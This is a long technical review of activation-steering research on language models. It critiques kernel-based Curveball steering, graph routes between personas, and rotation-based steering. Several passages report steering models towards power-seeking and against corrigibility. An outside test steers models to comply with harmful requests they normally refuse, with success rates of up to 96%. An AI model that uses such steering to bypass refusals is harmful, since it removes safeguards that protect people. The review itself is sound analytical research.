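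Curveball can't overshoot in this way because here it maps back to an average of training points. At any steering strength, it moves a point by at most the greatest distance between two training points. The result may therefore come from limiting how far points move rather than from following a curve. Scaling α with the radius would separate the two explanations.

### Eight traits in two models

In the main experiment, the team used instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini, a Microsoft model of about 4 billion parameters. They steered Llama only at layer 10 and Phi only at layer 22.

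Four of the traits came from multiple-choice questions. One power-seeking question is whether the model would like access to users' preferences and chat history, and the power-seeking answer is yes, in order to influence users. "Self-awareness" means correctly answering as an AI, for example by saying it hasn't eaten breakfast. The other four were styles of open-ended writing, which another language model rated from 0 to 100. A language model also wrote the training examples, about 2,000 to 4,900 contrasting pairs for each trait.

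The first four rows below show the percentage-point rise in the probability of the matching answer, and the last four show the rise in the rating.

| Trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
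| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In open-ended writing, it did better in three, worse in four and the same in one. On Llama, its average gain in the ratings was 28 points, compared with 49 for linear steering, largely because it was much worse at producing humour and rudeness. On Phi, the averages were 91 and 80 respectively.

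"Consistently" is therefore too strong for these results, and the paper's discussion of the open-ended traits makes more cautious claims than its abstract. The paper also gives scores of 12 for Curveball and 17 for linear steering in a passage on excitement and sadness, but these match neither row of the table.

Some of the largest numbers are hard to interpret. The average rating can rise by 100 only if every unsteered reply scored 0 and every steered reply scored 100. Phi's probability of giving corrigible answers can rise by 93.4 points only if it started at 6.6% at most, whereas Panickssery and colleagues found a starting probability of 57% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The paper defines the multiple-choice measure once as a change in probability and once as a maximum probability, so some entries may not be changes.

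If Phi did start that low, it may often have begun its answer with something other than the letter A or B. Steering could then raise the score by making Phi answer with a letter, even if its preference didn't change. Reporting the probabilities of both letters would show whether this happened.

Linear steering on Phi is also suspiciously weak on the multiple-choice questions, where it moved no answer by more than 2.9 points. It raised the open-ended ratings by 61 to 90, so the layer or the range of strengths may have been wrong for the multiple-choice format.

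### Strengths and side effects

Each entry in the table is the best result from a sweep over the steering strength α. The two sweeps don't share a scale, because α measures distance in activation space for linear steering and distance in the 20 kernel coordinates for Curveball. Comparing the best results is still reasonable if both sweeps extend far enough and both methods do similar damage at their best strengths. Raval and colleagues didn't match the methods on how much they change the activation or on side effects.

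The Curveball paper reports no measurements of side effects in the language models. It says it will measure "response quality" as well as the trait, but gives only trait scores, and a reply that just repeats one insult could get full marks for rudeness. The team also trained classifiers to detect the trait in the model's last layer, but these also measure the intended change. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the side effects of 23 methods, but did not include Curveball.

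Longer replies are an especially likely side effect of both methods, because the training examples differ in length as well as in the trait. The instructions for writing them asked for neutral replies that were short, impersonal and minimally informative, and for trait-filled replies with examples and flourishes. In the humour data, a neutral recipe for chocolate mousse takes one sentence, while the funny version rambles about whisking and a Disney song. Counting the words in the steered replies would have shown how much steering lengthened them.

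### Curvature or stretched coordinates?

To show that activations really lie on curved surfaces, Raval and colleagues measured how far apart pairs of activations are along a learned surface and in a straight line. They trained variational autoencoders, each a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an activation into a few latent numbers z and a decoder f reconstructs the activation from them. They then drew 500 random pairs of activations for each of the four multiple-choice traits and computed

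ratio = (length of the shortest path from z₁ to z₂) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

The numerator is the length of the decoded path in activation space, measured with the pullback metric from the previous section. The denominator is a distance between latent numbers. Raval and colleagues expected ratios near 1 if the space were flat. They found many ratios far above 1 and took this as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

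But the two distances are in different units, and a completely flat surface can give almost any ratio:

| Decoder | Shape of the surface | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| f(z) = 3z | Straight line | 3 for every pair |
| f(z₁, z₂) = (3z₁, z₂) | Flat plane | 1 to 3, depending on direction |
| f(z) = z², for positive z | Straight line | 3 from z = 1 to 2, and 5 from z = 2 to 3 |

Neither the main text nor the appendix corrects for this stretching. It is likely to occur because training the autoencoders pushes the latent numbers towards a spread of about 1, regardless of how spread out the activations are. If the activations varied by about ten units in each direction, ratios near 10 would be unsurprising even on a flat surface. Differences in spread could also explain the differences between traits.

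Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, give a more general reason to distrust the denominator. They proved that, under mild conditions, models that fit the data equally well agree on the length of the shortest path along the decoded surface. This agreement is not guaranteed for straight-line distances between latent numbers unless the decoder is restricted to surfaces without curvature. Retraining the same autoencoder can therefore change the ratio even when the activations stay the same.

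The appendix also describes training several autoencoders independently and averaging their metrics at each latent point. Independently trained autoencoders generally assign the same latent point to different activations, so it isn't clear what the average measures. Using one encoder with several decoders would avoid this problem.

A better ratio would divide the path length by ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, the straight-line distance between the decoded activations. This ratio would equal 1 for all three flat surfaces in the table and 1.38 for the arc from Monday to Thursday in the idealised week. *PersonaManifold* (2026) also uses a ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance, to predict when a curved path between personas will help.

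The published ratios can't show whether curvature explains why Curveball outperforms linear steering on some traits but not others. They cover only the multiple-choice traits, so readers can't check whether activations are flatter for humour and rudeness, on which linear steering did much better in Llama.

### Different pushes for different activations

Raval and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the ratio. They argue that different activations need different pushes, and that a single steering vector is a compromise between them. To illustrate, they divided Llama's non-corrigible activations into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors differed from the overall vector and formed groups. Curveball's pushes also varied in length, and their directions fell into two groups.

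Corrigibility on Llama is an odd choice of example, because it is the one multiple-choice comparison that Curveball lost. The two groups may also simply reflect the answer letters, since the team shuffled which answer was A and which was B. If they recorded activations at the answer letter, as Panickssery and colleagues did, the non-corrigible activations would include some for A and some for B. The vector to the corrigible answer would then point from A to B in one group and from B to A in the other. An ordinary steering vector averages out this difference, which is an advantage if the letter has nothing to do with corrigibility.

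This would also explain why the team found clearer clusters for the multiple-choice traits than for the open-ended ones, which have no answer letters. Colouring the points by letter would test this explanation.

More promising evidence comes from comparing the length of Curveball's push on each activation with the distance from that activation to its opposite in the training pair. The rank correlation was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking, the three multiple-choice traits on which Curveball beat linear steering in Llama. The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility, on which Curveball lost. For the four open-ended traits, it was between 0 and 0.14, and Curveball lost on three.

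The team suggests using this correlation to choose a method in advance. That is plausible, but they noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and they analysed only Llama. Phi would be a good test, since Curveball's largest success on that model was with corrigibility. Another test would be to average Curveball's pushes over many prompts and add the result as a fixed vector. If this worked equally well, the gains would not come from varying the push between activations.

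### Cost and an outside test

An ordinary steering vector requires one addition for each number in the activation. Curveball compares each new activation with every training example, then maps back twice, once to find the lost part and once to apply the push. With 2,000 examples and 2,048 numbers, this takes about 12 million multiplications per token, or about 1% of the arithmetic in a model with a billion parameters. The delay could be a larger share, but Raval and colleagues give no timings. Fitting the coordinates takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, which is why they limited the examples to 2,000.

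The need for many examples may have affected the results of an outside test by Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) in *Kernelized Activation Steering*. They steered three models to comply with harmful requests that the models would normally refuse. To limit side effects, they chose the layer and strength for each method that worked best without raising perplexity on ordinary text by more than 5%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The table shows each method's success rate on 100 harmful requests.

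| Model | Linear | Curveball | Kernelized activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91 | 2 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76 | 0 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 0 | 94 |

Curveball reached high success rates on Qwen and Gemma only at strengths that exceeded the perplexity limit. On Llama, its success rate stayed at or below 2.6% at every setting Abdullaev and colleagues tried. However, they were testing a competitor to their own method, and they fitted Curveball to only 256 examples, which they acknowledge may have put it at a disadvantage. The test shows that Curveball can fail badly with little data, but not how it would perform with the amount its designers used.

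Their own method also uses kernels, but it never has to map back. It gives each activation x a score,

score(x) = (average k(x, b) over examples b with the trait) − (average k(x, a) over examples a without it)

and moves the activation a short distance in the direction that raises the score fastest. With the kernel k(x, y) = x·y, this is ordinary steering. With a quadratic kernel, the score measures progress along the difference between the class averages in the long list of squares and products. Curveball follows the same difference after compressing the list to 20 coordinates, so the quadratic version gives some idea of what the extra coordinates contribute without the compression and the map back.

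Abdullaev and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about six behaviours, including corrigibility, with an instruction in the prompt that discouraged the behaviour. They used 50 questions to search every layer for the best setting, then tested that setting on another 50. They also measured general ability on five standard tests. The table shows averages, in per cent.

| Model and measure | Unsteered | Linear | Quadratic kernel |
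|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, target answers | 21.8 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general ability | 71.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Mistral 7B, target answers | 31.7 | 66.3 | 74.0 |
| Mistral 7B, general ability | 69.7 | 58.8 | 61.4 |

The quadratic kernel made little difference on Gemma. On Mistral, it improved control by almost 8 points and preserved slightly more general ability. Both methods still reduced the models' general ability by 8 to 14 points. The team would have missed this side effect if it had measured only the target answers.

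In the same experiment, linear steering raised corrigible answers from 0.05% to 71% on Gemma and from 20% to 80% on Mistral. Raval and colleagues used a single layer in each model, and linear steering on Phi produced a rise of 2.1 points. The models and prompts differ, but a search over layers might have removed much of the 91-point gap, Curveball's most striking result.

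## Personas: moving between characters along a curved path

Curveball steers one trait at a time, using examples with and without it. A character combines many traits, and characters can't all be ordered on one scale, so there is no obvious curve to fit. In *PersonaManifold*, Rui Xu, Yinghui Xu and Libo Wu steer from one character to another through others that the model represents similarly. They report that this route produces more coherent in-between characters than a straight line. Human ratings support this, but the evidence that curvature is the reason is much weaker.

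Part of their case against steering in a straight line comes from earlier work on personality. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that steering vectors for different traits overlap and that some traits barely respond. Doubling the strength of the "self-interested" vector raised the trait's score only from 13 to 21 out of 100, while "dependable" started at 94 and stayed there. Neither result requires a curved space, since directions can also overlap in a flat one and a score near 100 has no room to rise. For most traits, scores rose almost in proportion to steering strength, with correlations above 0.9.

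### Two thousand characters

The team collected about 2,000 personas, each a written description for the model's system prompt, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony". About 1,500 came from PersonaHub, a synthetic collection covering professions, backgrounds and values. The other 500 were literary characters from the CoSER collection.

Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B then answered 40 questions as each persona. The team adapted the questions from personality questionnaires. One question is what you would do at a networking event where you know nobody and the person next to you is looking at their phone.

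If h_ij is the activation at the end of persona i's answer to question j, and h_0j is the activation without a persona, the point for persona i is

x_i = average over the 40 questions of (h_ij − h_0j)

Each of the 2,000 points is a difference of centroids, so it is also an ordinary steering vector from the model's default character to a persona. The team used one middle layer in each model and kept the 200 to 500 principal components that cover 99% of the variation.

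By two statistical estimates, the personas vary in only 15 to 23 independent directions around any point. That doesn't show that the space is curved, since a flat space can also have 20 dimensions. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that 4 to 19 principal components, which are straight directions, covered 70% of the variation among 275 roles in three larger models.

Two thousand points are also very few for a space of 20 dimensions. Putting one point at each corner of a 20-dimensional cube would take more than a million points. Any path through the data therefore has to make long jumps between personas.

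### The route through other personas

The method has five steps:

1. Link each persona to its nearest neighbours, five times as many as the estimated number of dimensions, or roughly 100.
2. Give each link a length that counts movement in rare directions as longer.
3. Find the shortest route along the links from one persona to the other.
4. Smooth the route with a cubic spline and take ten evenly spaced points along it.
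5. Rescale each point and add it to the residual stream while the model writes.

For the second step, let Δ be the difference between two linked personas. Around each persona, the team finds the directions v_a in which its neighbours vary most, and the variance λ_a along each. The length of the link is

√( Σ (Δ·v_a)² / (λ_a + ε) )

averaged over the two personas it joins. The constant ε is tiny. If neighbours typically differ by 2 units in one direction and by 0.5 in another, a step of one unit costs 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. The route therefore prefers to change a character in ways that characters commonly differ.

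The formula has a flaw, at least as published. The sum covers only the 15 to 23 directions with the most variation, so movement in the remaining few hundred has no length. Those directions have the least variation, and the method was supposed to make movement along them the longest. The pullback metric of Wurgaft and colleagues avoids this by adding a small length in every direction.

In the fifth step, the team controls the size of the push separately from its direction. If p(t) is a point on the route, the steered activation is

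h′ = h + α · s(t) · p(t)/‖p(t)‖, where s(t) = (1 − t)‖x₁‖ + t‖x₂‖

The strength therefore changes steadily from the first persona's to the second's. A plain blend of two steering vectors gets weaker in the middle. If the vectors are equally long and perpendicular, the halfway blend is 71% as long as either one.

### Which distance predicts behaviour?

Before steering, the team checked whether personas that are close in activation space also behave alike. The models answered another 150 questions as each persona, 48 multiple-choice and 102 open-ended. The team defined behavioural distance by how often two personas chose different options and how much their written answers differed in meaning.

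They then built 10,000 triplets. Each contains an anchor persona, a similar persona from the 5% that behave most like it, and a dissimilar persona from the 20% that behave least like it. The dissimilar persona had to be at least three times as far from the anchor in behaviour as the similar one. A measure of activation distance is correct on a triplet if the similar persona is closer to the anchor by that measure, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for Llama.

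| | All directions equal | Rare directions count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| Route through neighbours | 65.8% | 68.2% |

All four scores are low for such clear contrasts. Psychology students who read the answers for 200 triplets agreed with the automatic label 86% of the time. The ranking was the same in Qwen and Mistral, where the full method scored 67.0% and 65.9%. The ranking also held on the multiple-choice answers alone, so it doesn't depend on how the team compared written answers.

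In the table, following the graph adds 3.7 points without direction weighting and 3.9 with it. Weighting adds 2.2 points to the straight line and 2.4 to the graph route. The team lists the four scores in order and credits the graph with only the increase from 64.3% to 65.8%. This understates the graph's contribution because it compares the weighted straight line with the unweighted graph route.

The weighted straight line uses the same weights everywhere. This changes distances but leaves the shortest path between two points straight, just as measuring a map in different units north–south and east–west would. The gain from weighting is therefore not evidence for curved steering. In Llama, weighting directions unequally would account for a little over a third of the improvement, and the graph would account for the rest.

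Even this division is uncertain, because the paper gives two scores for the graph without weighting, 65.8% in one table and 63.8% in another. Both seem to be for the same method, since the steering scores are identical. If the lower figure is right, the graph adds only 1.7 points to the straight line and weighting adds another 4.4, so most of the improvement would come from treating directions unequally.

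### Curved or clustered?

Measuring distances along a graph can also help predict behaviour when the space is flat. If personas form separate clusters, a route through neighbours has to cross the few links between clusters, which makes members of different clusters seem farther apart. This would improve predictions if members of the same cluster behave alike.

To measure curvature more directly, the team used Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the neighbours of two linked points:

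curvature = 1 − (average distance needed to move one set of neighbours onto the other) / (distance between the two points)

On a sphere, the two sets of neighbours are closer together than the points themselves, so the value is positive. On a saddle, they are farther apart, so the value is negative. The team found mostly positive values for professional personas and negative values for fictional characters.

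On a graph, curvature values can also describe clusters. Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, explain that links with negative curvature are bottlenecks and links with positive curvature belong to well-connected communities. They also prove that, when noise is low, links between distant parts of a manifold have strongly negative curvature, and they use this to find and delete false links. The personas' values could therefore reflect a tight group of similar professionals and a scattering of unusual fictional characters.

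The team checked whether crowding explains the difference in curvature between professional and fictional characters, and found that the difference remained among personas in equally crowded regions. This makes uneven sampling a less likely explanation, but a persona can have many close neighbours and still be next to a bottleneck. The two groups also come from different collections, so some of the difference could be due to how their descriptions are written.

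### From pediatrician to trial lawyer

For the steering test, the team chose 200 pairs of personas: 50 for which the graph route was longest relative to the straight line, 50 for which the two were most alike, and 100 at random. They generated at least 20 turns of dialogue at each of ten points along every path.

One example from the first group runs from the conflict-averse pediatrician to a confrontational trial lawyer. In the prompt, a colleague has publicly criticised your work in a meeting. Halfway along the straight line, the model's answer begins "I would both appreciate and challenge the criticism" and then alternates between the two. Halfway along the graph route, the answer is to calmly accept the valid points and ask for a follow-up meeting to present evidence. As in the weekday experiments, both paths start and end with the same answers, so the comparison covers only the characters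 in between.

The table shows Llama's average scores on the 50 pairs whose paths differ most. Higher is better for all three scores, according to the team.

| Path | Coherence | Smoothness | Manifold adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Spherical interpolation | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Graph route, no direction weighting | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Graph route, no smoothing | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
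| Full method | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Spherical interpolation turns gradually from one steering vector to the other without getting shorter in the middle. It resembles the simple correction suggested for the weekday chord, pushing each point back out to full distance from the centre. The correction did little here, so most of the straight path's incoherence must have another cause. The full method also kept most of its advantage, with a coherence of 0.69, when the team fixed α instead of adjusting it to the size of the push.

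The unsmoothed route moves in straight segments from one real persona to the next, yet it achieves about two-thirds of the full method's gain in coherence. On Mistral, it matches the full method's coherence and slightly exceeds its adherence. Passing near real personas therefore seems to matter more for coherence than following a smooth curve, although smoothing helps the traits change steadily.

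Each persona has about 100 links, so many pairs are probably only two or three links apart. Steering "halfway" between the pediatrician and the lawyer may therefore amount to steering towards a third character in the collection, such as a diplomatic manager. If so, using that character's ordinary steering vector could give a similar result.

### What the scores reward

Manifold adherence can't provide independent evidence for the graph route. It measures how close a path's points are to observed personas, using the same graph distance that the route minimises, so a route through those personas has a built-in advantage. The model's replies don't affect the score. Even with this advantage, the full method scores 0.62, which means that the average distance from its points to the nearest persona is 38% of the 95th-percentile pairwise distance. Much of the route still lies in gaps between observed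 personas, though it is supposed to be well supported by them.

Coherence is the average similarity in meaning between the model's replies at one point on the path. A character who contradicts themselves should score badly, but one who gives nearly the same reply to every prompt would score almost perfectly. Coherence also doesn't depend on who the character is, so it would be high even if every point between pediatrician and lawyer produced a consistent character unrelated to either.

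Smoothness comes closer to measuring progress. The team scores five broad personality traits at each point, using the questionnaire procedure of Feng and colleagues, and counts how often a trait moves towards its value in the target persona. Random movement would score about 0.5, so the straight path's 0.52 is close to chance. However, a tiny step counts as much as a large one, and noisy ratings can hide a steady trend split into ten small steps. If the two personas barely differ on a trait, the direction of change is mostly noise.

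The external benchmarks show the same ranking on these pairs in Llama:

| Measure | Straight line | Spherical interpolation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaScore, from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.71 |
| Steadiness of trait changes | 58.4% | 61.2% | 72.8% |
| Trait expression, from 0 to 100 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 76.5 |

Two of these measures are a poor fit for in-between characters. PersonaScore comes from *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which uses language models to grade replies against a written description of the persona. A point partway between two personas has no description, and the steering paper doesn't explain which description the graders used. Trait expression measures how strongly a trait shows. The team treats higher scores as better, but a character halfway between timid and forceful should be only moderately forceful.

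The human ratings are the best evidence in the paper. Three psychology students rated 100 dialogues from 1 to 5 on how much the character seemed like a coherent, real person. The graph route averaged 3.82 and the straight line 3.41. The gap was wider for pairs with very different paths (3.91 versus 3.18) than for pairs with similar paths (3.72 versus 3.65). These ratings don't depend on any geometric measure. Like the coherence score, though, they measure whether the character is believable, not whether it is the intended one.

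A control could separate the two by replacing each intermediate point with a randomly chosen persona from the collection, at the same steering strength. If the random personas were equally coherent, coherence would be evidence only that the method lands near real characters. To test whether it lands near the right ones, someone could write descriptions of intermediate characters in advance, put them in the system prompt, and compare the prompted model's behaviour with the steered model's. The experiments also don't test whether either path reduces general ability, as steering with persona vectors can.

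### The path-ratio rule

The team proposes using the graph route when it is more than 1.2 times as long as the straight line. About 60% of random pairs exceed this threshold.

The benefit depends strongly on the ratio. On the triplet test in Llama, the graph distance beat the straight-line distance by 11.7 percentage points in the quarter of cases with the highest ratios, and by 1.4 points in the quarter with the lowest. In steering, the graph route improved coherence by 0.14 for the 50 high-ratio pairs and 0.02 for the 50 low-ratio pairs, and smoothness by 0.17 and 0.02. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because two paths that nearly coincide can't give very different results, so the more useful finding is that the graph route did better where the paths differ.

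These results support any threshold between 1.2 and about 1.5 equally well. Since 40% of pairs have ratios below 1.2, the whole low-ratio group falls below that threshold, and the high-ratio group starts at about 1.5. The 100 random pairs should include many with ratios in this range, but the paper doesn't report their scores separately. It does describe one such pair, an accountant and a street artist with a ratio of 1.41, for which coherence rose from 0.62 to 0.71.

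The team also did not report testing the rule on unseen cases. That would require fixing the threshold, choosing new personas, and checking whether the ratio predicts which pairs benefit.

It is also unclear what the ratio measures. The published route length is in units of local variation, while the straight line is in ordinary activation units. The same kind of mismatch undermined Curveball's ratio. The ratio could then be high even in a flat space, because two personas differ in a direction where activations vary little. The team treats a ratio of 1 as flat, so it may have used ordinary lengths for this calculation, but the paper doesn't say so.

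Ordinary lengths would cause a different problem. *Parallel Transport Unfolding* (2018) points out that shortest paths on a graph zigzag between data points, which distorts their length, and that sparse data makes this worse. As a rough illustration, 2,000 points drawn from a normal distribution with equal spread in 20 dimensions form a completely flat cloud. If each point is linked to its 100 nearest neighbours, the shortest route between a typical pair still goes through one other point and is about 1.3 times as long as the straight line, because no point lies close to that line.

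The most common ratios for personas were between 1.15 and 1.25, so most of them could arise without any curvature. Real personas vary more in some directions than others, which would change the flat baseline, so the team would need to calculate that baseline for its own data. The team tested its distance estimates on a sphere and a rolled-up sheet, where they correlated with the true distances at 0.86 to 0.94. However, both surfaces have only two dimensions, and the team sampled them with 5,000 points.

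Choi and Weber (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from similar ratios in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. They compared graph distances with straight-line distances between emotions. The ratios, excluding the highest and lowest tenths, ranged from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma 2 9B and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral 7B. Choi and Weber describe these spaces as "almost Euclidean", or nearly flat. The emotions formed a V, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions along the arms. Using graph distances captured this shape better in one dimension but made little difference in two or more.

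The ratio may also partly reflect how different two characters are. When lengths are measured in the ordinary way, directly linked personas have a ratio of exactly 1, and they are also the most similar pairs. Two similar characters are likely to blend coherently on any path, unlike a peacemaker and a fighter. Comparing high-ratio and low-ratio pairs with the same straight-line distance would show whether the ratio adds information beyond that distance.

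The rule may not be needed, since someone who has already collected 2,000 personas could use the graph route for every pair. Building the graph takes about 15 minutes per model, and finding a route takes less than a millisecond. On low-ratio pairs, the graph route scored about as well as the alternatives, although spherical interpolation did slightly better on Mistral in both coherence and smoothness.

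## Keeping a straight step close to natural activations

The route between personas required collecting 2,000 characters, and the spline through the weekdays required labels in a known order. Other methods need only an ordinary steering vector, and they limit how far it can move the activation from those the model normally produces. If this prevents most side effects, fitting a curve for each concept is unnecessary.

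### Length and direction

Adding a vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction. If μ is a steering vector of length 1 and λ is the strength, then

‖h + λμ‖² = ‖h‖² + 2λ(μ·h) + λ²

The middle term depends on the angle between the activation and the steering vector, so the same step affects different tokens differently. The table shows what happens to an activation of length 10 when λ = 5.

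| Starting angle to the steering vector | New length | Change of direction |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 13.2 | 19° |
| 90° | 11.2 | 27° |
| 120° | 8.7 | 30° |

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) attributes much of the damage done by steering to these uncontrolled changes in length. The paper finds that true and false answers produce activations of almost the same length in Llama 3.1 8B, with averages less than 1% apart at every layer. It concludes that the model represents truthfulness in an activation's direction, so steering should change only the direction.

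Current models also rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it, so the layer's output depends only on the activation's direction. But the layer adds that output to the original, unscaled activation. If steering doubles the activation's length, everything that later layers add has half as much relative weight.

### Turning part of the activation

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within one fixed plane. The first axis of the plane, b₁, is a difference of centroids. The second, b₂, is the main direction in which that difference varies from layer to layer, adjusted to be perpendicular to b₁. If Ph is the part of the activation that lies in the plane, rotating it to an angle θ gives

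h′ = h − Ph + ‖Ph‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

For example, if the first two coordinate axes span the plane, rotating (3, 4, 12) to 0° gives (5, 0, 12). The length is still 13, and the third coordinate hasn't changed. An adaptive version rotates only the activations that have a positive component along b₁.

In one experiment, Vu and Nguyen steered a model between sadness and happiness in steps of 10°. Another model, which rates emotion, scored the replies for happiness. The score rose gradually from 0° to 140°, stayed high until 180°, and fell sharply between 290° and 310°. When asked how it was feeling, the steered model described itself as "just numb" at 0° and "absolutely fabulous" at 230°.

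The main experiments steered six models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, between refusing and complying with requests. The adaptive rotation succeeded almost exactly as often as ordinary addition with carefully tuned strengths. This is unsurprising, because the steering happens just before each layer processes the activation. Once the model has rescaled the activation, adding a vector is equivalent to rotating towards it. Rotation mainly makes tuning easier, since an angle has a fixed range and the same meaning at every layer.

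The choice of plane made more difference. In the comparison with addition, both methods moved the activation within the plane that contains it and the steering vector. For Qwen2.5 7B, the perplexity of generated text averaged 4.8 around the circle in that plane and peaked at 33, while in the fixed plane it averaged 2.1 and never exceeded 2.8. In the activation's own plane, general ability also fell at most angles, but not near 90°.

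The geometry could explain this. The activation's own plane contains the whole activation, so rotating to 0° replaces all of it with the steering vector, including any information about the prompt. Rotating to 90° changes little if most activations are already nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. The fixed plane contains only a small part of each activation, so rotation leaves the rest unchanged at every angle.

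The fixed plane also has drawbacks. Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text, with refusals in unexpected languages. Even with the rule, Qwen2.5 3B lost general ability between 160° and 280°. Vu and Nguyen calculated perplexity with the unsteered model, which assigns lower perplexity to compliant answers than to refusals, so a lower score doesn't always indicate better writing.

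### Turning the whole activation

You and colleagues rotate in the activation's own plane, but only part of the way. If ω is the angle between the activation and μ, and t is the fraction of that angle to cover, then

h′ = ‖h‖ · [sin((1 − t)ω) · h/‖h‖ + sin(tω) · μ] / sin ω

This is the shortest path on a sphere, and it preserves the length exactly. A gate sets t separately for each token. It leaves an activation unchanged unless the activation points far enough away from μ, and beyond that threshold it rotates the activation more the further away it points.

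They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Both scores below are percentages. The first averages three multiple-choice measures. The second multiplies the share of written answers that are truthful by the share that are informative, because a model that always declined to answer would otherwise count as fully truthful.

| Model | Method | Multiple choice | Truthful × informative |
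|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 38.2 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Contrastive activation addition | 40.5 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rotation with gate | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unsteered | 39.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Contrastive activation addition | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rotation with gate | 51.6 | 77.8 |

Rotation did clearly better on multiple choice and somewhat better on written answers. But large rotations still have side effects, even though they preserve the activation's length. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, raising the maximum rotation from zero to t = 1 increased accuracy on one multiple-choice measure from 27% to 46% but reduced the share of informative answers from 96% to 12%. The combined score for written answers peaked near t = 0.5.

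The formula suggests that this happens because rotation removes more of the original activation as t increases. If the original starts at a right angle to the target direction, the rotated activation keeps 71% of it at t = 0.5, 31% at t = 0.8 and none at t = 1, so an activation can have exactly the right length and still contain no information about the question.

### Separating the angle from the length

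The method of You et al. differs from ordinary addition in several ways at once, including the gate and the size of the turn at each token. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tried to isolate the effect of length. They tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, toxicity and two sets of texts labelled by sentiment.

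They first confirmed that these concepts depend on direction. On TruthfulQA, linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations were 81.6% accurate. Accuracy was still 81.1% after every activation was rescaled to the same length, while probes given only the length reached 53.8%, close to chance. The same pattern held in Gemma 2 9B, where the standard deviation of length was about 53% of the average, compared with 6–9% in the Llama and Qwen models. Gemma's activations therefore do not lie close to a single sphere, but rotation can still preserve each one's length.

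The team then fixed the direction and varied only the length. They measured the direction by a concept score γ, the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and the steering vector. Perplexity below is given as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the task gain is in percentage points.

| γ | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task gain, original length | Task gain, 20% longer |
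|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 152 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

Aparin and Gaintseva emphasise that the extra length reduces perplexity by a factor of 1.8 at the highest strength, but perplexity is still 84 times normal there, which makes the model useless. At γ = 0.3, which already gives most of the benefit, the length makes almost no difference. The angle matters far more than the length for both the intended effect and the side effects.

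They suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for other information. The next layer can't benefit from this directly, since it rescales both versions to the same input. The advantage must come when later layers add their outputs to the activation. If those layers respond badly to heavy steering, their outputs would do less damage to a longer activation.

Adding a steering vector in the ordinary way also lengthens the activation. If the two start at right angles, adding enough of the vector to reach γ = 0.3 makes the activation 5% longer, and reaching γ = 0.7 makes it 40% longer. When the team chose the amount separately for each token so that addition and rotation reached the same γ, addition did less damage than rotation at high strengths. With one fixed strength for all tokens, restoring the original length after adding the vector made little difference to task scores or perplexity.

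These results make it unlikely that length alone explains the large gap between rotation and addition in You and colleagues' experiments. The gate and the amount of rotation at each token are more likely causes. An additive method with the same gate and angles would test this. Some evidence against this explanation comes from *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), where a gated rotation protects the model better against harmful prompts than a matched additive step does.

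The papers also measure steering strength on different scales. Turning an activation halfway from a right angle towards the steering vector (t = 0.5) gives γ = 0.71, the strongest setting in the table. Such settings may have left the written answers in You et al. intact because the gate turns many activations by less than the maximum. Aparin and Gaintseva steered every token, including those in the passages they used to measure perplexity.

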